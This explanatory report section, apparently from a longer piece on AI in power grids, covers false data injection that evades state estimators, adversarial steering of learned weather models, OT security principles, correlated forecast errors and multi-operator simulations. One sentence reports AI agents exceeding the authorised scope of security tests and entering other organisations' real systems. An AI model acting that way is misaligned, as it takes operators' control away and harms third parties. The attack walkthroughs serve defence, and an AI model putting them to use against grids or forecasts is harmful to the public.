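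## Attacks, shared inputs and interacting models

A simulator exercise with planted errors tests one operator and one assistant. It can't show what happens when an attacker alters the data, when several models receive the same wrong input, or when different operators' models react to one another.

### False readings that pass the checks

Operators can't measure everything on a grid, so a program called a state estimator works out the voltages and flows from meter readings. It has more readings than it needs, so it can detect faulty ones. Suppose two lines bring 60 MW and 40 MW into a substation whose customers draw 100 MW. If an attacker changes the first reading to 80 MW, the readings show 120 MW arriving and 100 MW leaving, and the program raises an alarm. If the attacker also changes the customers' reading to 120 MW, the figures balance and the program raises no alarm.

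Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, show that this weakness affects any detector, including a learned one, that only looks for readings at odds with the physics. Such a detector measures how far the readings are from a physically possible state of the grid, so it can miss balanced false readings, which describe a possible state. An attacker doesn't need the grid's exact specifications to produce them. Xiao and Weng did so for simulated grids of 14 to 200 buses, using past measurements and the general form of the power flow equations.

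A false estimate can also cause safeguards that depend on it to fail. If a line is at 99% of its rating but is estimated to be at 85%, a shield could allow a switching action that overloads the line.

Detectors can look for other signs of an attack, such as unusual network traffic. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that combined traffic with electrical measurements. It scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that balances missed attacks against false alarms when they shuffled the half-second samples before dividing them into training and test data. The score fell to 0.88 when they tested it only on later samples.

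On recorded substation traffic, a detector that used only the pattern of messages caught 87 to 98% of attacks that changed the pattern, but only 11 to 35% of those that altered the values inside messages. The pattern doesn't contain those values, so a better algorithm would not fix this. On a simulated grid, balanced false readings evaded detection from all three views that Hoque and colleagues considered.

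A test that learns how voltages across the grid normally vary together worked better, and can catch states that are physically possible but unusual. In simulations of a 118-bus grid, it detected every attack that shifted the estimate by at least 0.05 degrees of voltage angle per step. At 0.02 degrees per step, it detected 48% of attacks, compared with 14% for a test that looked for sudden changes over time. Both tests had a false-alarm target of 5%. If that applied to each run, a control room that ran either test every five minutes would get about 14 false alarms a day.

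Other defences use information that the attacker lacks. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) points out that an attacker and a detector who learn from the same measurements are evenly matched, and also gives the detector the grid's layout. Moving-target defence, the subject of *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025), makes the attacker's information out of date. For example, the operator can slightly change the electrical properties of some lines, so false readings based on the old values no longer balance.

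### Altered weather observations

A learned weather model starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere, which draws on data from satellites, ships, aircraft and ground stations in many countries. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) tested how far an attacker could shift a forecast by slightly altering this estimate. They tested Google DeepMind's GenCast on 100 cities, each with a random date in 2022. For each city, an algorithm searched for the pattern of tiny changes that would most increase the wind, temperature or rain forecast there for two days later.

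The table gives the size of the changes as a percentage of the typical error in a short-range forecast. Imgrund and colleagues set a maximum of 0.25%, which they consider a cautious estimate of what someone who controlled one satellite could achieve.

| | Wind | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change needed to forecast a false extreme | about 0.08% | about 0.08% | under 0.05% |
| Average effect of a 0.25% change | 111 km/h faster | 24.6 °C hotter | 221 mm more in 12 hours |
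| Chance of detecting a change just large enough for a false extreme | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.2% |

The detection figures assume that the weather service knows the normal amount of noise exactly, so detection would probably be worse in practice. The method could also hide real events. In rerun forecasts of past disasters, it removed Cyclone Amphan's heavy rain and moved Hurricane Katrina's landfall away from New Orleans.

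A test with random sensor noise would not reveal this weakness. Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Fails* that random changes to the starting data have little effect on the average forecast of FourCastNet, an older learned model. Changes designed to distort the forecasts shifted predicted temperatures substantially, even when the researchers altered only temperatures over South America. In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) also steered learned weather models with small, localised changes.

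An attack would be harder in practice than in these studies. Imgrund et al. and Arif et al. both had full access to the models. Many leading weather models are public, but an attacker without access would have to work by trial and error. At two forecasts a day, 1,000 trials would take about 500 days. Imgrund et al. also altered the finished estimate of the atmosphere instead of the raw observations. Combining a satellite's data with other sources might blur a finely tuned pattern, and the attacker would have to keep altering the data as new forecasts replaced the old. Some results would also look wrong to any forecaster. When the researchers hid the European heatwave of 2006, the model forecast temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea.

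One defence is to train a model on manipulated examples. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) found that this made a forecast of Germany's total wind output much more robust. Imgrund and colleagues think this training would probably take too much computing power for a global weather model, or make its forecasts worse.

Another proposed defence is to check each forecast of extreme weather against a physics-based model. This should help if input changes tuned to the learned model have little effect on the physics-based one. But a service that checks only forecasts of extremes would miss an attack that hides a storm, so it needs to run both models every time. Even then, a disagreement would not prove an attack, because learned models sometimes detect real extremes earlier than physics-based ones.

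Imgrund and colleagues argue that weather services should delay large-scale use of learned models unless they can fully trust their data. Their results are a good reason not to base warnings on a learned model alone, but a weaker reason not to run one alongside a physics-based model, as ECMWF does, because no one has yet shown that the attack works on raw observations. For a forecast that could trigger an evacuation, a service could also rerun the model several times, leaving out a different satellite operator's data each time. If a hurricane's predicted landfall moves 300 km when one operator's data are missing, forecasters should examine those data before relying on them.

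### The December 2025 principles

Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors or controls physical processes, such as the computers that operate circuit breakers. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries wrote together, sets out four principles for using AI in it:

1. **Understand AI.** Staff should learn how it can fail or come under attack, and keep the skills to work without it.
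2. **Consider whether AI suits the task.** An operator should first check whether an established method would do, then examine the risks from data, suppliers and connections to older equipment.
3. **Establish governance and assurance.** Named people should be responsible for the system, and staff should test it away from live equipment first.
4. **Build in oversight and failsafes.** Staff should monitor the system, keep people involved in critical decisions and be able to bypass the AI.

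In its summary of the guidance, the US National Security Agency advises operators to adopt AI only when the benefits clearly outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025).

Large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information. An operator could still use one to look up a procedure or compare options, as long as she bases her decision on measurements and solver results.

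The most useful technical advice is to separate the AI system's network from the control network. The control network should send data out to the AI system, which should have no permanent connection back in. For example, a demand model could run on an office network and receive meter readings through a one-way link. Its forecast could return as a file that a separate program checks for format, age and plausible values before the scheduling software uses it. An intruder who took over the model could then send a bad forecast but not a command to a circuit breaker. The outgoing data also need protection, because a central store of grid measurements could help someone plan an attack.

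In mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that AI agents had exceeded the authorised scope of cybersecurity tests and entered other organisations' real systems. These incidents are a strong reason to keep general-purpose agents separate from control networks.

Separation fails if a supplier has added AI to a control device without the operator's knowledge. CISA advises operators to require suppliers to disclose any AI features and where the models run. Operators should also ask whether a product works without a constant internet connection, and keep the ability to turn off its AI features. A grid company should put these conditions in the purchase contract, because it has much less bargaining power once the equipment is installed.

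### One wrong weather forecast

Sound models can fail together without an attack when they share a flawed input. For example, a grid's wind, demand and import plans for 6 p.m. might all use the same weather forecast, which predicts slightly milder and windier conditions than actually occur.

| | Planned | Actual | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind output | 1,000 MW, at 9 m/s | 702 MW, at 8 m/s | 298 MW |
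| Demand | 10,000 MW, at 5 °C | 10,180 MW, at 2 °C | 180 MW |
| Imports | 200 MW | 50 MW, because the neighbouring grid used the same forecast | 150 MW |

The total shortfall is 628 MW. If the operator holds 490 MW of reserve, as in the earlier example that treated wind and demand errors as independent, it is 138 MW short. The wind and demand models may both have been exactly right for the weather forecast they received, so testing either on observed weather would find no fault. The test has to use archived weather forecasts and add up the errors of all the models for the same hour. A fallback demand forecast based on the same weather forecast would also be wrong.

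The effect of shared errors grows with the number of wind farms. If each of *n* farms has a typical forecast error of *s*, and every pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, the typical error of the total is

*s* × √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ*)

A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. With errors of 10 MW per farm, the totals are:

| Correlation | 10 farms | 100 farms |
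|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 MW | 100 MW |
| 0.3 | 61 MW | 554 MW |
| 1 | 100 MW | 1,000 MW |

Ten farms with independent errors therefore have a combined error of about 32 MW, because many of the errors cancel. If they all share one error, nothing cancels and the total is 100 MW. Even a modest correlation removes most of the benefit of adding farms. Going from 10 farms to 100 cuts the error per farm from 3.2 MW to 1 MW if the errors are independent, but only from 6.1 MW to 5.5 MW at a correlation of 0.3.

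An operator can estimate the correlation between farms' forecast errors from past data, but should do so separately for stormy and cold days. A weather front that arrives earlier or later than predicted can make every farm's forecast wrong in the same direction, so an average over ordinary days may understate the correlation.

### When operators' models react to one another

Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, simulated how a grid might perform as more of its operators adopt AI (*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, 2025). They adapted an existing mathematical game in which generators choose how much power to produce and aggregators choose how much customer demand to serve. Each player tries to maximise its own payoff, which falls if total supply and demand don't match.

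At each step, one randomly selected operator can change its plan. It chooses an action with a probability proportional to

exp(*T* × payoff)

so it usually picks a good action but occasionally a bad one. A higher *T* makes bad choices rarer. If *T* times the difference in payoff is 7, an operator chooses the worse of two actions about once in 1,100 turns.

In the main experiment, operators with AI could choose from every possible action, while the others could only make small changes to their current plan. Tapia and colleagues increased the number of operators with AI from one of each kind to twelve, and ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps. With a few AI users, the grid reached its best performance faster than with one of each kind. As the number of AI users rose further, more runs later fell towards a much worse but stable state.

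The likely cause is that an operator with a full range of actions sometimes makes a large mistake that the next operator to act may be unable to compensate for, while operators limited to small changes make only small mistakes. RAND's public summary says that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves, but the working paper found that the operators without AI helped keep the grid stable.

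The simulations are weak evidence about real grids. The working paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the original game's results. The game has no overloaded lines or cascading failures. In the main experiment, "AI" meant only a wider range of actions. Giving operators faster decisions, more reliable communications or better choices did not cause the same decline. The result therefore supports limiting how far a model can change an operator's plan in one step, but it can't show what share of operators can safely use AI.

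An earlier RAND report, *The use of AI for improving energy security* (van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, 2024), modelled the benefits separately. In its model of one very cold week in Europe, software that adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. Software that moved demand to cheaper hours improved reserves but hardly affected prices, and automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. Results for a single week are not enough to estimate annual savings.

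Van Soest and colleagues also found that combining AI applications did not necessarily improve every aspect of energy security. Applications can interfere with each other. For example, if software in 100,000 homes moves 2 kW of demand per home to the cheapest hour, demand in that hour rises by 200 MW. Each shift makes sense for the individual customer, but together they may create a new peak that the demand forecast did not include.

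### What regulators and system operators can require

Buying systems from two companies gives little protection against a shared failure if both use the same weather forecast, cloud service or underlying model, so a regulator should ask for a list of each system's inputs and suppliers. A less accurate second forecast can be worth buying if its errors are less correlated with those of the first. Suppose the current forecast has a typical error of 200 MW. Averaging it with an equally accurate forecast whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with those of the current one reduces the typical error to 195 MW. Averaging it instead with a forecast that has a typical error of 250 MW but a correlation of only 0.3 reduces it to 182 MW.

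**Joint exercises.** Grid operators, weather services and major suppliers should practise together for a failure that affects them all. For example, the weather service could announce at 4 p.m. that it no longer trusts its satellite data. Each grid operator would have to decide whether to buy more reserve, and the exercise would show whether several were counting on the same power plants or imports.

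**System-level simulation.** Van Soest and colleagues recommend that regulators create sandboxes, controlled settings where companies can test AI before using it on the grid. A sandbox that tests one product at a time would miss the failures described here. A regulator or system operator should instead

1. connect the companies' models to one simulated grid, exchanging only inputs and outputs so that the companies can keep their models private
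2. increase the number of operators using models from one to all of them, because a successful pilot with one says little about widespread use
3. give every model the same wrong weather forecast, then test false meter readings and the sudden loss of a common supplier
4. record the largest power shortage, the worst overload and the time to recover, as well as the average cost.

They should repeat the simulation when a widely used model changes or many more operators adopt one. If the grid fails only above a certain level of use, the system operator can restrict how much each model may change a plan at once, then rerun the simulation to check that the restriction works.
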